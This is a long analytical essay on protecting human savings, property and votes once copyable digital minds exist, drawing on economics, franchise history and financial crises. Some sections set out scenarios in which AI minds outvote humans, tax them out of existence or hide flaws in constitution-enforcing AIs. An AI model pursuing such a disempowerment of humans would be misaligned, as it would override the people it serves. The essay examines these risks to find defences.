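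The main legal protection is a *pre-emption right*, which lets existing shareholders buy new shares in proportion to their holdings before anyone else can. In the example, the retiree could buy 100 new shares at 10 each. She would then own 200 shares worth 11,000, which is her original 10,000 plus the 1,000 she paid. If she had no cash, she could sell her rights, provided the firm allowed it. Each right lets the holder buy a share worth 55 for 10, so it is worth 45. Her 100 rights would bring in 4,500, which would cover her loss.

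British and European Union law gives shareholders of public companies this right when the company sells shares for cash, unless they vote to give it up. In Delaware, where most large American companies are registered, shareholders have it only if the company's charter grants it. The main American stock exchanges generally require a shareholder vote before a company sells a large block of new shares below the market price. Private companies aren't bound by the exchange rules, but shareholders of both private and public companies can sue directors who breach their fiduciary duty by selling shares cheaply to themselves.

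Vladimir Nesov, who writes on the forum LessWrong, doubts that owning shares would pay for survival in the very distant future, because dilution could shrink a stake over astronomical time and owners may not be able to reinvest in whichever firms matter by then. Dilution of 0.1 percent a year would hardly matter over a human retirement, but it would leave a digital mind with almost none of its original stake after 10,000 years. Growth could more than make up for this while it lasted, but Nesov objects that the reachable universe contains a fixed amount of resources.

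### Taxing land at what someone else would pay

Many economists like land taxes because taxing land does not reduce the amount of it. The nineteenth-century American writer Henry George proposed a single tax on land to replace all others. According to Asterisk's *The Georgist Roots of American Libertarianism*, the tax would have equalled the full rental value of the land without its buildings. An owner would owe the same whether she built a factory or grew roses. George's admirers see this as an advantage because it pushes land towards whoever can earn the most from it.

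Under a land value tax, beings that earn little from their land would be the first to lose it. In an online exchange about whether humans could retire safely among AIs, one participant asked what would happen if the AIs agreed with Henry George that land should be taxed on its value. The participant's flat could hold several hundred server racks, so he could never pay the tax. He said the AIs might also tax atoms, and the carbon in his body earns nothing. He expected eight trillion working AIs to set such taxes high enough to drive eight billion idle humans extinct.

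Near data centres, a tax on the full rental value of land could quickly outgrow a resident's income. Northern Virginia Magazine's *Data Center Developer Offers Ashburn Homeowners $4.4 Million Per Acre* describes an offer for a neighbourhood of about 150 homes on 130 acres, which comes to about 3.8 million dollars per home. If land rents for 5 percent of its price, the tax would cost each household about 190,000 dollars a year, which exceeds the income of four in five American households.

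The median price of land in the same county was about 125,000 dollars an acre, according to *Data Centers Are Outbidding Home Builders for America's Land*, an article by the National Association of Home Builders. At that price, the tax would be about 5,400 dollars. It would rise 35-fold because of what someone else wanted to do with the land, while the household's income and way of life stayed the same.

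The example overstates the tax on any single house, because the developer wants the whole site. One plot in the middle of a neighbourhood is worth much less to someone building a data centre, so a careful assessor would tax it less.

Under present law, landowners profit when land prices rise. FOX 5 DC's *Virginia farm worth $2M listed at $50M* reports on a family that hopes to sell its farm to a data centre developer. But if a land tax took the whole rent, a buyer would pay almost nothing for the land, so the family would have to leave without the money to buy another farm.

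A tax on the atoms in people's bodies makes less economic sense than a land tax, though it looks more frightening. A person's body contains about 13 kilograms of carbon, and all human bodies together contain about a tenth of a billion tonnes, while the air holds thousands of times as much. A tax based on the carbon's value to anyone else would therefore be very small. A tax high enough to kill people would be an attack, and other AIs could recognise it as one. A land tax at the market rate would be harder to recognise as an attack, because it could starve people while every official applied the same rule to everyone.

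Whether a land tax starves people or feeds them also depends on who receives the money. In *Data Centers Provide Property Tax Relief for Homeowners*, a post on a Virginia political blog, Bader notes that data centres pay almost half of Loudoun County's property tax revenue, which lets the county tax homeowners at lower rates. The homeowners elect the county government. A reader's comment under *Why Georgism lost its popularity* identifies suburban homeowners as the group with the most votes and the strongest reason to oppose a land tax, because their homes are all the wealth they have. Homeowners would lose this protection if their votes stopped influencing tax policy.

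### Investing to keep ahead of the tax

Another participant in the exchange replied that humans could buy index funds, gold or perhaps Bitcoin, which would grow in value with the economy. A land tax would ideally rise more slowly than the value of these assets, unless land became especially scarce.

This works if the tax rises steadily. A land tax is another necessity, so the earlier survival condition applies. If investments return 20 percent a year and the tax starts at 5,400 and rises by 18 percent a year, a holding of 270,000 can pay it for ever. But if the tax jumps to 190,000 because a data centre wants the site, she needs 9.5 million at the same rates. NAHB reports that land along one Texas highway was selling for more than 350,000 dollars an acre by 2026, up from 20,000 to 40,000 a few years earlier. To keep up, an investor's assets would have had to grow about ninefold in those years.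 She could move to cheaper land, as long as some remained that nobody else wanted.

Governments can also tax the assets she buys. A yearly wealth tax of 2 percent would cost her as much as a manager who stole 2 percent a year. Gold did not protect Americans who obeyed the 1933 ban on hoarding it, because they had to hand it in for $20.67 an ounce and the government raised the price to $35 the next year.

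The second reply in the exchange was that AIs who taxed humans out of existence would have to fear that others could do the same to them. This precedent argument is weaker for a land tax than for robbery. An AI that already puts its land to the most profitable use can pay the tax, so it need not fear the rule that ruins a human neighbour. AIs that own a great deal of land would have the most reason to object, since the tax would take their rent too. They might side with humans, but they could also settle for an exemption for AI landlords only.

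### How far the defences hold

An *indexed* claim rises with prices. Many governments sell indexed bonds, and the United States raises its state pension in line with inflation each year. Indexing would have protected the woman with the fixed pension, provided that the index was accurate and the increases came in time. Reinhart and Sbrancia note that price controls made official figures understate inflation after the war. For several years after 2007, Argentina's government reported inflation of about 10 percent while private economists estimated 20 to 25 percent. If prices rose by 25 percent a year, an indexed payment that rose by 10 percent a year lost almost half its purchasing power in five years.

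Delays in adjusting payments for inflation matter most when prices rise very fast, as they did in Germany in 1923. If prices rise by half every month, a payment that is one month out of date has lost a third of its value. Payments tied to an index of average prices would also fall behind the cost of food if food prices rose faster than other prices.

Constitutions usually forbid the state to take property without compensation, but courts seldom treat a general tax as a taking. In 1995 Germany's constitutional court suggested that taxes on wealth and income together should leave owners with about half of what their property yields. In 2006 it said this was not a binding limit.

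A precise rule can hold up better. Since 1978, California's constitution has capped the basic property tax at 1 percent of a home's assessed value, which can rise by no more than 2 percent a year until the home changes hands. A retiree who owed 5,000 dollars in tax when she bought her home would owe at most about 7,400 after 20 years, however much a data centre would pay for the site. Virginia, like other American states, lets counties tax farmland on its value as farmland. Both rules limit taxes based on what the land would be worth in its most profitable use. But recent buyers in California pay far more tax than their neighbours do on similar houses, and the voters who put the cap in the constitution can also remove it.

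Owning property in several countries protects a saver if only one of them reduces her wealth, but many did so at once after 1945. Reinhart and Sbrancia calculate the average real interest rate on government debt in seven countries with large war debts. It was negative in all of them except Belgium, and the negative rates ranged from minus 0.3 percent a year in the United States to minus 6.6 percent in France. A saver who had divided her money equally among the seven countries' debt would have lost about 2.4 percent a year, ignoring exchange rates, and more than half of her wealth by 1980. Capital controls would have kept most savers from spreading their money this way.

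A biological human would have done better with shares in many countries than with bonds in many countries. But she has to live on a particular piece of land, and owning foreign shares does not prevent whoever governs it from raising the tax.

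## Voting when minds can be copied

State pensions and California's property tax cap will last only while enough voters want them. Elections have favored retirees because there are many of them, and because younger voters have parents and expect to grow old. Digital minds that can be copied could legally outvote retirees within two years.

Suppose a country with 200 million human voters gives the vote to 10,000 digital minds, and every digital mind copies itself once a month. There are 164 million digital voters after 14 months and 328 million after 15, so they outnumber the humans before the end of the fifteenth month. A human population growing by 2 percent a year would need more than 500 years to grow by the same factor.

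*Sharing the World with Digital Minds* (Shulman and Bostrom, 2020) shows that this problem follows from widely held principles. Equal votes, non-discriminatory welfare payments and the freedom to reproduce would together be enough to entitle a huge digital majority to control transfers and the system of property rights.

Human incomes could collapse before that majority changed any law. If the state divides 4 trillion a year equally, 200 million humans get 20,000 each. As digital minds multiply, each share of the same budget falls to about 7,600 at the end of the fifteenth month and about 1,400 three months later. A digital mind could live well on that. In one of Shulman and Bostrom's examples, the energy that sustains a human for a month runs ten digital minds for a year, so a human needs 120 times as much energy as a digital mind. At that ratio, if a human needs 20,000 a year, a digital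 mind needs about 170. Humans would do even worse if the state allocated money by how much good it does, since the sum that keeps a human alive for a day would keep a digital mind alive for four months.

A critic on the Effective Altruism Forum, in *Questions about and Objections to 'Sharing the World with Digital Minds' (2020)*, objects that the paper conflates the claim that a single digital mind might gain more from a given resource than any human could with the claim that digital minds might be far more numerous. Only the number of minds matters in an election, since a mind that enjoys life a thousand times more than a human still casts one vote.

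Bostrom and Shulman (2023), in *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*, conclude that once someone can mass-produce minds that reliably support any cause, a democracy must either change the rule of one person, one vote or regulate the making of minds. Whoever produces the minds need not be a digital mind. At 170 a year each, 200 million loyal voters would cost about 34 billion a year, and several technology companies now each earn more than that in annual profit. Eighteenth-century Scottish landowners did something similar on a small scale when they split the feudal titles to their estates into parcels just big enough to carry a vote and gave them to friends who would vote as they were told.

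### What a poor majority would vote for

*A Rational Theory of the Size of Government* (Meltzer and Richard, 1981) gives the standard account of how a majority taxes a rich minority. In its model, the state taxes all earnings at one rate and pays everyone the same sum. If the average income is 60,000 and a voter earns 20,000, each percentage point of tax costs her 200 and brings her 600. She would vote for a rate of 100 percent if people kept working as much, but they work less as taxes rise, which shrinks the income the state can share out. She therefore prefers the rate at which a further rise would no longer leave her better off.

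The poorer the voter, the higher the rate she prefers. The rate that wins a majority is therefore the favourite of the voter in the middle, with half the electorate richer and half poorer. If we ignore the smaller effect that the payments themselves have on work, that rate is

*t* = (*m* − 1)/(*m* − 1 + *mb*),

where *m* is the average income divided by the middle voter's income. The number *b* measures how strongly people respond to tax: if the share of their income that they keep falls by 1 percent, average income falls by about *b* percent. With *b* at 0.5, a middle voter who earns two thirds of the average chooses a tax of 40 percent, and one who earns a third chooses 57 percent. One with no income chooses 67 percent and goes no further, because a higher rate would raise less money.

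Suppose in the country with the copies, humans receive 60,000 a year on average, all of it from property, while each digital mind earns 200. At the end of the fifteenth month, the middle voter is a digital mind that prefers a tax rate of 66 percent. After the tax and the payment, the average human has about 20,500 and each digital mind has about 8,800. Three months later there are eight times as many digital minds. The tax rate has hardly changed, but the average human has only about 13,800, less than she needs to live.

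By then each digital mind has only about 1,750, so the majority would have its own reasons to stop the copying. But a mind that cares about its copies as much as itself would want to continue, because the eight of them would have 14,000 in total, up from 8,800 when there was only one.

The model omits capital and saving, which matter to people who live on property. It also assumes a flat tax, equal payments, a balanced budget, and voters who understand the effects of taxes and vote on nothing else. Meltzer and Richard note that a pensioner with a large income from property would sensibly support taxes on wages and oppose taxes on property. An automated economy would have few wages to tax, so taxes would have to fall on property owners.

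Owners might respond to taxes more strongly than workers do, by saving less or moving their capital abroad. If *b* were 2, even a voter with no income would choose a tax rate of only 33 percent. But a country's existing factories and data centres can't shrink quickly, and its land can't shrink at all. A new majority could therefore be tempted to take most of their value in a single tax and promise never to do so again.

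Data from existing democracies give the model little support. The model predicts that redistribution grows as the gap between average and median incomes widens. Gouveia and Masia (1998), in *Does the Median Voter Model Explain the Size of Government?*, tested this on American states from 1979 to 1991 and did not find it. Luo, Pickering and Santos Monteiro (2017), in *Inequality and the Size of Government*, note that other data have often contradicted the prediction. Luo (2021), in *Inequality and the size of US state government*, also found that the prediction failed in American states, and built a version of the model in which people differ in capital income as well as wages.

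### What happened when poorer people got the vote

In the nineteenth century, Western elites gave the vote to people who then had the power to tax them. In *Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?*, Acemoglu and Robinson (2000) argue that they did so to prevent revolution. In their model, the poor can threaten a revolt only occasionally. The elite could offer them money instead of the vote, but everyone knows the payments will stop once the danger has passed. The vote is a more believable promise because it changes who decides later. Earl Grey, the prime minister who widened the British electorate in 1832, said he wanted to make a revolution unnecessary. Acemoglu and Robinson also think that redistribution after these reforms helps explain why inequality rose and then fell in many Western countries, although much else changed in the same decades.

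The argument that elites granted the vote because people could revolt is discouraging for humans who can no longer threaten anyone. If it is right, an elite with machines for soldiers has less reason to keep honouring those humans' right to vote. Digital minds that could revolt might obtain the vote whether or not humans thought they deserved it.

The political scientists Kenneth Scheve and David Stasavage doubt that poor voters' self-interest explains much about taxes on the rich. Their book *Taxing the Rich* (2016) compares top income and inheritance tax rates in 20 countries over about two centuries. Wider voting rights did little to raise these rates, while mass mobilisation for war, especially the First World War, did far more. The top American income tax rate rose from 7 percent in 1915 to 77 percent in 1918, while countries that stayed out of the war generally raised theirs much less.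 Scheve and Stasavage attribute the wartime increases to beliefs about fairness. The state was conscripting poor men while many owners profited, and voters came to think that it should conscript wealth as well. A digital majority that did all the work, and perhaps all the fighting, could make the same case for taxing humans who live on dividends.

In *Democracy, Redistribution and Inequality* (2013), Acemoglu, Naidu and colleagues compared countries before and after they became democracies, controlling for lasting differences between countries and for changes in national income. Tax revenue rose markedly as a share of the economy, but inequality showed no reliable change overall, and it tended to rise where land ownership was very unequal or the middle class was not much richer than the poor. They suggest that the rich may capture a democracy, that it may serve the middle class instead of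 the poor, or that it may open new careers in which some former outsiders pull ahead of the rest. In a column for VoxEU, they distinguish the legal power that comes with a vote from the actual power that comes with money and organisation.

Democracy did not leave owners as a group with a poorer economy either. According to CDEP's *Democracy, Inequality, and Economic Development* (2016), a Columbia University project page, the same researchers found that becoming a democracy raised a country's output by about 20 percent over 25 years.

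This record is fairly reassuring about ordinary majorities, but less so about majorities made up of copies. Newly enfranchised workers belonged to different churches and parties, hoped to own a house or a shop, and read newspapers that rich men owned, so owners could win many of them over. Millions of copies of one mind, built to support one programme, would have no such divisions for owners to exploit, and they could become a majority before owners learned how to appeal to them.

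### Property rights without votes

One remedy is to give digital minds the property and contract rights that Salib, Goldstein and Assadi propose, but not the vote. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse see a case for letting digital people hold property, make contracts and sue humans who harm them. They don't ask for every possible right, because some would give digital people more legitimate power and so make a takeover easier.

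Nearly nine in ten residents of Qatar and the United Arab Emirates are foreigners, who do most of the work and have no political rights, while citizens receive much of the oil and gas money. This arrangement has lasted for decades, but both states decide who may enter and can deport workers who cause trouble. A human minority that denied votes to copied minds would need the same power over them, even though they would outnumber it and might run its police.

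Property is also less secure for people without votes. Federal law once barred Japanese immigrants from becoming American citizens. In 1913 California prohibited anyone ineligible for citizenship from owning farmland, and the immigrants this targeted could not vote against it. Digital minds that knew this history would not much trust their property titles, which would weaken the stake in the law that was meant to keep them peaceful. They could still try to influence human voters, and one with a billion dollars could pay for campaigns, newspapers and very persuasive conversations.

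### Limiting copies, or dividing one vote among them

Shulman and Bostrom test limits on copying by asking whether people would accept the same limits on human births. If people could pour garden waste into a reactor and get a baby every few minutes, they argue, societies would restrict births to protect the welfare system. The state might issue permits, or make parents post a bond large enough to meet the child's needs.

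A bond protects the welfare budget but does little to protect elections, because a rich sponsor would pay it. A quota protects elections better. If the number of digital minds could grow by only 2 percent a year, the 10,000 would need about 500 years to outnumber 200 million humans. That is long enough for a retiree, but not for a human who expects medicine to keep her alive for a thousand years.

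A quota on copying works only if almost nobody evades it, because a single unregistered mind that doubled monthly would become more than 200 million within 28 months. Bostrom and Shulman therefore think society would need to see what happens inside privately owned computers. They suggest a digital inspector could search a machine, report any crime and then erase its memory of everything else. They would also allow limits on the political power of illegally made copies, so that nobody gains from making them. Neither measure would bind other countries, and one that let its digital population grow could become much stronger than those that obeyed the quota.

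Shulman and Bostrom also suggest that anyone who makes copies should have to share their vote with the copies. In the example, the 10,000 original minds and all their descendants would have 10,000 votes in total, however many copies they made, so copying would bring no political gain.

A rule that makes copies share one vote depends on knowing what counts as a copy. A company could evade it by training new minds from scratch, or by varying copies' musical tastes and phrasing until no two looked alike, while keeping their opinions about taxes the same. After a thousand years of separate experience, two real copies might also have less in common than human siblings, yet each would still have only a fraction of a vote.

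The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel, in *The Full Rights Dilemma for A.I. Systems of Debatable Personhood* (2023), imagines a "fission-fusion monster", a mind much like a human's that can divide and merge whenever it likes. It might be one person on Monday and a thousand on election day. If each part had a vote, it could divide to elect its favourite candidate, but if the whole had one vote, a part that chose to stay separate would lose its say. *Comment on “Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society”* objects more generally that Bostrom and Shulman's list adapts the spirit of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights to a world where, the critic thinks, the categories behind that declaration will no longer fit.

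### Separate chambers and constitutions

A country could keep one chamber of parliament for humans and require its consent to any tax or change in property law. Humans would then have a veto no matter how many minds sat in the other chamber.

Cyprus tried something like this in its 1960 constitution, which required tax laws to win separate majorities among the Greek Cypriot and Turkish Cypriot members of parliament. The Turkish Cypriot members used the rule to block tax laws. In November 1963 the president proposed to abolish the separate majorities, along with other safeguards, and fighting broke out between the communities the next month. A veto over taxes gives the minority power over the whole state, so the majority soon has a strong motive to remove the veto.

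British landowners lost a similar veto peacefully. In 1909 the House of Lords, where they were heavily represented, rejected a budget that included new taxes on land. The government won two elections and threatened to have the king appoint several hundred new lords, enough to outvote the existing ones. In 1911 the Lords gave up the power to block money bills. A chamber reserved for humans could be pressured in the same way if the majority could decide who counted as human, for instance by including emulated brains.

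Constitutions often require more than a simple majority for amendments, but this matters much less against a population that doubles every month. If an amendment needed three quarters of all voters, the digital minds would reach that share in the sixteenth month, nearly seven weeks after they first became a majority. If it needed 99 percent, they would reach that in the twenty-first month. A clause that forbids any amendment would still need judges to apply it, and the majority would eventually choose the judges. General laws could also avoid the clause, as in the imagined vote to remove oxygen from the air.

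Bostrom and Shulman suggest AI systems as guardians. Engineers could build a mind committed to enforcing a constitution or the rights of a minority, then copy it exactly so that its commitment would not fade as those of human institutions do. The same method could make a tyranny permanent. Two parties who distrust each other might build the enforcer together, but the more capable one could hide a flaw that the other would miss. The less capable party could instead design the enforcer and let the other inspect it, if it can build one good enough for the job. Humans might still manage that while digital minds are roughly their equals, but later they would be relying on whatever they had already built.

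Shulman and Bostrom also consider using copying to protect humans, by creating a large majority of happy digital minds that want to preserve the arrangement and pass that wish on to their successors. They note that people already protect minorities who cost a lot to support, such as the elderly, the disabled and the British royal family. Humans might likewise survive as a minority protected by the votes of loyal digital minds rather than by military force.

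Choosing a mind's loyalties before it exists may be wrong. Many people would object to parents who altered an embryo's genes to make the child obedient. Shulman and Bostrom answer that a digital mind has no natural default preferences, so its programmer must choose some. They add that mild respect for humans need not cause inner conflict in a digital mind, as it might in an engineered child. Even if they are right, the majority would stay loyal only while nobody else mass-produced minds with other loyalties.

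### Denying votes to minds that may matter as much as humans

Every remedy that keeps humans in charge gives some minds less say than others, and those minds may have done nothing to deserve it. Adam Bradley and Bradford Saad illustrate this in *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment* (2025) with Emma, a digital mind whose abilities and interests resemble an ordinary adult's. She must obey laws and economic rules that she had no part in making, and she can't vote, own property or sign a contract of her own accord. Others look after her welfare when it benefits them. Bradley and Saad think this plausibly wrongs her, because a rational being has a strong interest in having a say over the arrangements that govern her life.

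Shulman and Bostrom ask whether favouring humans over such minds would resemble a doctrine of racial supremacy. They propose that two beings with the same abilities and the same conscious experience have the same moral status, regardless of what they are made of or how they came into existence. This principle fits an emulated human brain exactly, but it does not fit every AI system, since some would differ from a human more than a human differs from a cat.

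Equal moral status need not mean equal votes. Bostrom and Shulman say that practical reasons can justify treating two beings of equal moral status differently in law. Children and foreign residents matter as much as anyone else, yet most countries don't let them vote in national elections. Their situation is only partly comparable to Emma's, because children grow up and many foreigners can vote in another country, while Emma would have no other country and might wait forever for a vote.

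Shulman and Bostrom hope to reduce the conflict by settling the division of resources in advance. They compare giving everything to humans, giving everything to digital minds, and giving digital minds 99.99 percent and humans 0.01 percent. Someone who wants the greatest total welfare should find the third option almost as good as giving digital minds everything. Humans might find it at least 90 percent as good as having everything themselves, if digital minds made the world rich enough. At present, 0.01 percent of the world's income would give each person about 1.40 euros a year. The economy would have to grow roughly ten-thousandfold before the human share gave each person today's average income, and even more if the human population grew.

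Shulman and Bostrom say the harder task is to keep one side from trampling the other after a settlement. Whoever has the larger share will also have most of the votes, unless the settlement deals with voting.

### The law in 2026

No country gives AI systems a vote, and several US states have passed or proposed laws denying them personhood. Idaho passed such a law in 2022 and Utah in 2024. A bill in Oklahoma would do the same, according to Public Radio Tulsa's *Oklahoma lawmaker proposes bill to prohibit AI from reaching personhood status* (2026). Its sponsor, Cody Maynard, thinks AI should have no more rights than a hammer. A Missouri Senate bill would go further by declaring AI non-sentient and barring it from owning property, marrying a person or directing a company, according to KBIA's *Missouri legislators are concerned about artificial intelligence, want regulations* (2026). In September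 2026 a Kentucky legislator, Adrielle Camuel, was preparing a bill to confirm that AI is not a person, according to James (2026), in *Proposed Kentucky law would ensure AI isn't considered a 'person'*.

The sponsors are mostly worried about blame. Maynard wants to stop a company from holding its software responsible for a car crash, and Camuel's bill would prevent people from using AI to avoid criminal liability. The Missouri bill would also rule out the property rights that Salib, Goldstein and Assadi recommend.

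These are ordinary state laws, which a later legislature can repeal. They also may not cover the digital minds with the strongest claim to a vote. If a dying citizen has her brain scanned, the emulation will remember voting and may ask to stay on the electoral roll, and a court would then have to decide whether the voter had died.

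## Savings and pensions through wars, inflations and revolutions

Governments run by humans have several times destroyed a whole country's savings. The record since 1900 is the best available evidence on how long a holding lasts when its owner has no other income. A holding counts as ruined here if it loses at least 90% of its purchasing power through seizure, default or inflation.

### What shares have returned

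A dollar invested in American shares at the start of 1900, with dividends reinvested, had grown to 3,296 dollars after inflation by the end of 2025, or 6.6 percent a year, according to Dimson, Marsh and Staunton's *Global Investment Returns Yearbook 2026* (2026). A dollar in long-term government bonds became 7.50 dollars, and a dollar in short-term government bills became 1.80. Returns have been lower this century. According to UBS's *Global Investment Returns Yearbook 2025* (2025), global shares have returned 3.5 percent a year after inflation since 2000, 4.3 percent better than cash, so cash must have lost about 0.8 percent of its purchasing power each year.

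*Global Stock Markets in the Twentieth Century* (Jorion and Goetzmann, 1999) covers share prices in 39 markets. Between 1921 and 1996, American prices rose by 4.3 percent a year after inflation, faster than anywhere else, while the median for the other countries was 0.8 percent. Over 75 years, a holding grows about 23-fold at the American rate and less than doubles at the median rate.

These figures leave out dividends, so they understate what shareholders earned. But they do show what would have happened to the capital of a retiree who spent her dividends. In the median country, that capital would have grown very slowly.

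According to the *Credit Suisse Global Investment Returns Yearbook 2018* (Dimson, Marsh and Staunton, 2018), all 23 markets with records back to 1900 closed at some point, mostly in wartime. Trading resumed in 21 of them, which have continuous records of returns. Russia and China closed their markets after communist revolutions and did not reopen them until the early 1990s. The yearbook assumes that shareholders and domestic bondholders lost everything in Russia in 1917 and in China in 1949.

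Share prices gave owners little warning that a market would close. NBER's *A Century of Global Stock Markets* (1997), which summarises an early version of Jorion and Goetzmann's research, reports that markets that disappeared fell by 27 percent in the year before they closed, while those that closed and later recovered fell by 16 percent. Shares fall that far in ordinary recessions, so an owner who sold after every such fall would often have sold when no closure followed.

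### Why surviving markets mislead

*Survivorship bias* is the error of judging a risk only by the cases that survived it. Imagine ten countries with equally large stock markets. A revolution destroys one market, and the other nine return 5 percent a year for 50 years. A researcher who studies only the surviving markets will report a return of 5 percent a year. An investor who owned shares in all ten countries earned 4.8 percent a year, and a family that invested only in the destroyed market has nothing.

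Leaving out failed markets only slightly overstates the returns of a global investor. NBER reports that a world index built only from markets since their last interruption rose by 5.35 percent a year from 1921 to 1995. An index that included failed markets, assuming they lost half their value, rose by 4.74 percent. Russia accounted for about 6 percent of the world's share value at the end of 1899, and losing 6 percent once in 126 years lowers the average yearly return by only about 0.05 percentage points. Most savers, however, kept most of their money in their own country.

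American share returns are also a misleading guide to the rest of the world. American shares made up 15 percent of the world market at the end of 1899 and about 62 percent at the start of 2026. In 2018 Dimson and colleagues calculated that shares had returned 6.5 percent a year since 1900 in the United States and 4.5 percent elsewhere. Over those 118 years, a dollar grew to 1,654 dollars in the United States and to about 180 abroad.

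Anarkulova, Cederburg and O'Doherty (2021), in *Stocks for the Long Run*, tried to correct for both problems. They gathered about 2,700 years of returns from 39 developed countries, including during war, hyperinflation and exchange closures, and classified each country by how developed it looked at the time. They then simulated 30-year investments by drawing from this record. An investor had a 12.1 percent chance of ending with less purchasing power than she started with, compared with 1.2 percent using American data alone. In the worst 5 percent of cases, she kept less than 47 cents of each dollar, and in the worst 1 percent, less than 14 cents.

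Japan had the world's largest stock market at the end of 1989, and its shares lost 21 percent of their real value over the next 30 years. If that loss had been spread evenly, at about 0.8 percent a year, a retiree who began with 25 years' worth of spending would have run out after about 23 years. The actual fall came early, when she would have been selling shares to live on, so her money would probably have run out sooner.

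A market can also survive while some of its owners lose everything. In *Financial Markets in the Face of the Apocalypse*, Białkowski and Ronn (2014) report that Jorion and Goetzmann assumed a market lost 75 percent of its value when it closed for good. Białkowski and Ronn think the loss should be 100 percent, and they apply this to Germany after 1933, Austria after 1938 and France after June 1940, and to Russia and China. They argue that purchasing power means nothing to people without basic rights, and that a regime that strips one group of its rights can do the same to others.

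This description is too harsh for the average German shareholder, who still owned shares after the war, but it is accurate for Jewish owners. The Nazi government made them register their property in 1938, took a fifth and then a quarter of it as a levy, and from November 1941 confiscated whatever remained when it deported them. Germany's record of share returns is continuous through those years, but it does not capture this kind of loss, which a small, clearly marked minority has most reason to fear.

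### Rentiers in France, Germany and Russia

In 1913, a French family could live on government bonds. The franc had kept its gold value for a century, and 100,000 francs in 3 percent bonds paid 3,000 francs a year. In *Capital in the Twenty-First Century*, Piketty calculates that French prices rose by about 13 percent a year from 1913 to 1950, roughly a hundredfold. The bonds still paid 3,000 francs, which in 1950 bought what 30 francs had bought in 1913.

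Owners of other assets lost too. Piketty estimates that French wealth fell from about seven years' national income before the First World War to less than three in 1950, and that physical destruction explains no more than about a third of the fall. Rent controls held down the income from houses. The state nationalised large banks, coal mines and the carmaker Renault after 1944, and in 1945 it imposed a one-off tax of up to 20 percent on the largest fortunes. Many families also sold assets to keep up their old way of life, as though the losses were temporary. A family that had spread its money across bonds, houses and shares would have kept more than one that held only bonds, but it would have lost money on all three.

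Germany's inflation was much faster. By November 1923, one new mark replaced a trillion old ones. The government's war debt of 154 billion marks was worth about 15 pfennigs in pre-war money, so the state in effect owed nothing to the citizens who had lent to it.

Creditors recovered a little through the courts and parliament. That same month, the country's highest civil court ruled that a borrower could not pay off a mortgage in worthless paper money. The government responded with a decree limiting repayment to 15 percent, and after protests, parliament passed more generous laws in July 1925. The table shows how much these laws restored to someone who held 10,000 marks before the war.

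| Form of the savings | Amount restored in new marks |
|---|---|
| Mortgage on someone else's property | 2,500 |
| Company bonds | 1,500 |
| Savings bank deposit | At least 1,250 |
| Government bonds held since before July 1920 | 1,250, paid out over 30 years |
| Government bonds bought later | 250 |

The state treated its own creditors worst, although buying war bonds had been a patriotic duty. Mortgage holders did best, but even they lost three quarters of their capital and could not demand repayment until 1932. At 5 percent interest, a widow's 10,000 marks would have earned 500 marks a year, while the 1,250 marks she got back would earn little more than 60.

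Germans who had learned from 1923 to avoid paper savings still faced heavy losses a generation later. The currency reform of 1948 left savers with about 6.50 new marks for every 100 old ones. Owners of houses and factories fared much better, but a law of 1952 charged them half the value of their 1948 property to compensate refugees and people whose homes the war had destroyed. They could pay over 30 years, at roughly 1.7 percent of the original value a year, and rapid growth made this bearable.

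In February 1918, Russia's Bolshevik government annulled all the bonds issued under the tsars. Foreign holders received nothing. Russians of modest means who held up to 10,000 roubles were supposed to get certificates in a new loan, but inflation was so severe that by 1924 the state was exchanging 50 billion old roubles for one new one. The government had already seized the banks, and it took over large industry in the summer of 1918, so a Russian who owned bonds, bank deposits and shares lost all three within months.

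More than a million French people held Russian bonds, which banks and newspapers had recommended to small savers as safe. They had put some of their money abroad, as a careful investor should. In the 1990s, Russia agreed to pay France $400 million to settle the old claims, a tiny fraction of what the bonds had been worth.

### Pension accounts that became promises

During the 1990s, Argentina, Hungary and Poland let private funds manage part of workers' compulsory pension contributions in individual accounts. Many workers could choose whether to join. Elected parliaments in all three countries later voted, in peacetime, to take back much or all of the money.

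| Country and law | What the state took | What savers received |
|---|---|---|
| Argentina, Law 26,425 of November 2008 | All accounts, about 30 billion dollars from 9.5 million people | State pension rights for the years they had paid in |
| Hungary, laws of late 2010 | The accounts of about 97 percent of 3 million members, worth about 14 billion dollars | State pension rights, plus any gains above inflation |
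| Poland, law of December 2013, in force 2014 | 51.5 percent of each account, about 50 billion dollars in all | A credit in the state system that grows with the economy |

Argentina took over its private pension funds during the world financial crisis, when they had lost value, and its president presented the takeover as a rescue. The government had already caused the funds losses by pressing them to lend to it before it defaulted in 2001. Workers with small balances may have gained from a state pension, but those with large balances had them replaced by a pension that later governments could let inflation erode.

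Hungary let members of private pension funds keep their accounts but made it hard to do so. Members returned to the state system automatically unless they objected in person by the end of January 2011. The government announced that those who objected would earn no further rights to a state pension, even though their employers would still be paying into it. About 100,000 people kept their private accounts. The state used the money it took to pay off debt and cover its own spending, and most of it was gone within a few years.

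Poland took mostly its own government bonds from the pension funds and cancelled them, which lowered its official debt by almost a tenth of national income. It still owed the savers pensions, but it recorded that debt as entries in the state pension system, which official debt does not include. Because the entries rise with national income, and Poland's economy grew quickly, many savers may have lost little. In 2015 the country's constitutional court upheld most of the law, treating the money in the funds as public. The savers had accounts in their names, received yearly statements and could leave the money to heirs, but their right to it was weaker than ownership.

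None of these cases counts as ruin, since nobody lost nine tenths of a pension overnight. The three governments replaced property with a promise from the state, and savers lose little from that as long as the state needs their votes and has the money to pay them. None of the cases caused a general collapse of trust in property. The governments left houses and bank accounts alone, and people could see that these pension accounts were a separate category.

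### Bonds that kept paying

The British government paid interest on bonds called *consols* for more than 250 years. It created them in the early 1750s by combining several older debts, and they had no repayment date. It kept paying through the wars against Napoleon and both world wars, and redeemed the last of them in 2015. It cut the rate from 3 percent to 2.5 percent between 1889 and 1903, but holders who refused the lower rate could have their money back.

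Consols protected rentiers for about the first of the two centuries after Napoleon. British prices were slightly lower in 1914 than in 1815, so the interest bought at least as much as before, apart from a small cut in the rate. Prices then rose about a hundredfold over the next hundred years. In the final year, 1,000 pounds of consols paid 25 pounds, which bought what 25 pence would have bought in 1914. French rentiers suffered the same loss in 37 years, so they had less time to notice it. A family that spent its interest would have become poor in either country.

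Shares did better in the countries that avoided disaster. The United States, Canada, Britain, Sweden, Switzerland, Australia and New Zealand have had no revolution, hyperinflation or foreign occupation of their mainland since 1900. Bondholders there still lost heavily after 1945, when governments held interest rates below inflation, but shareholders could live on their dividends throughout.

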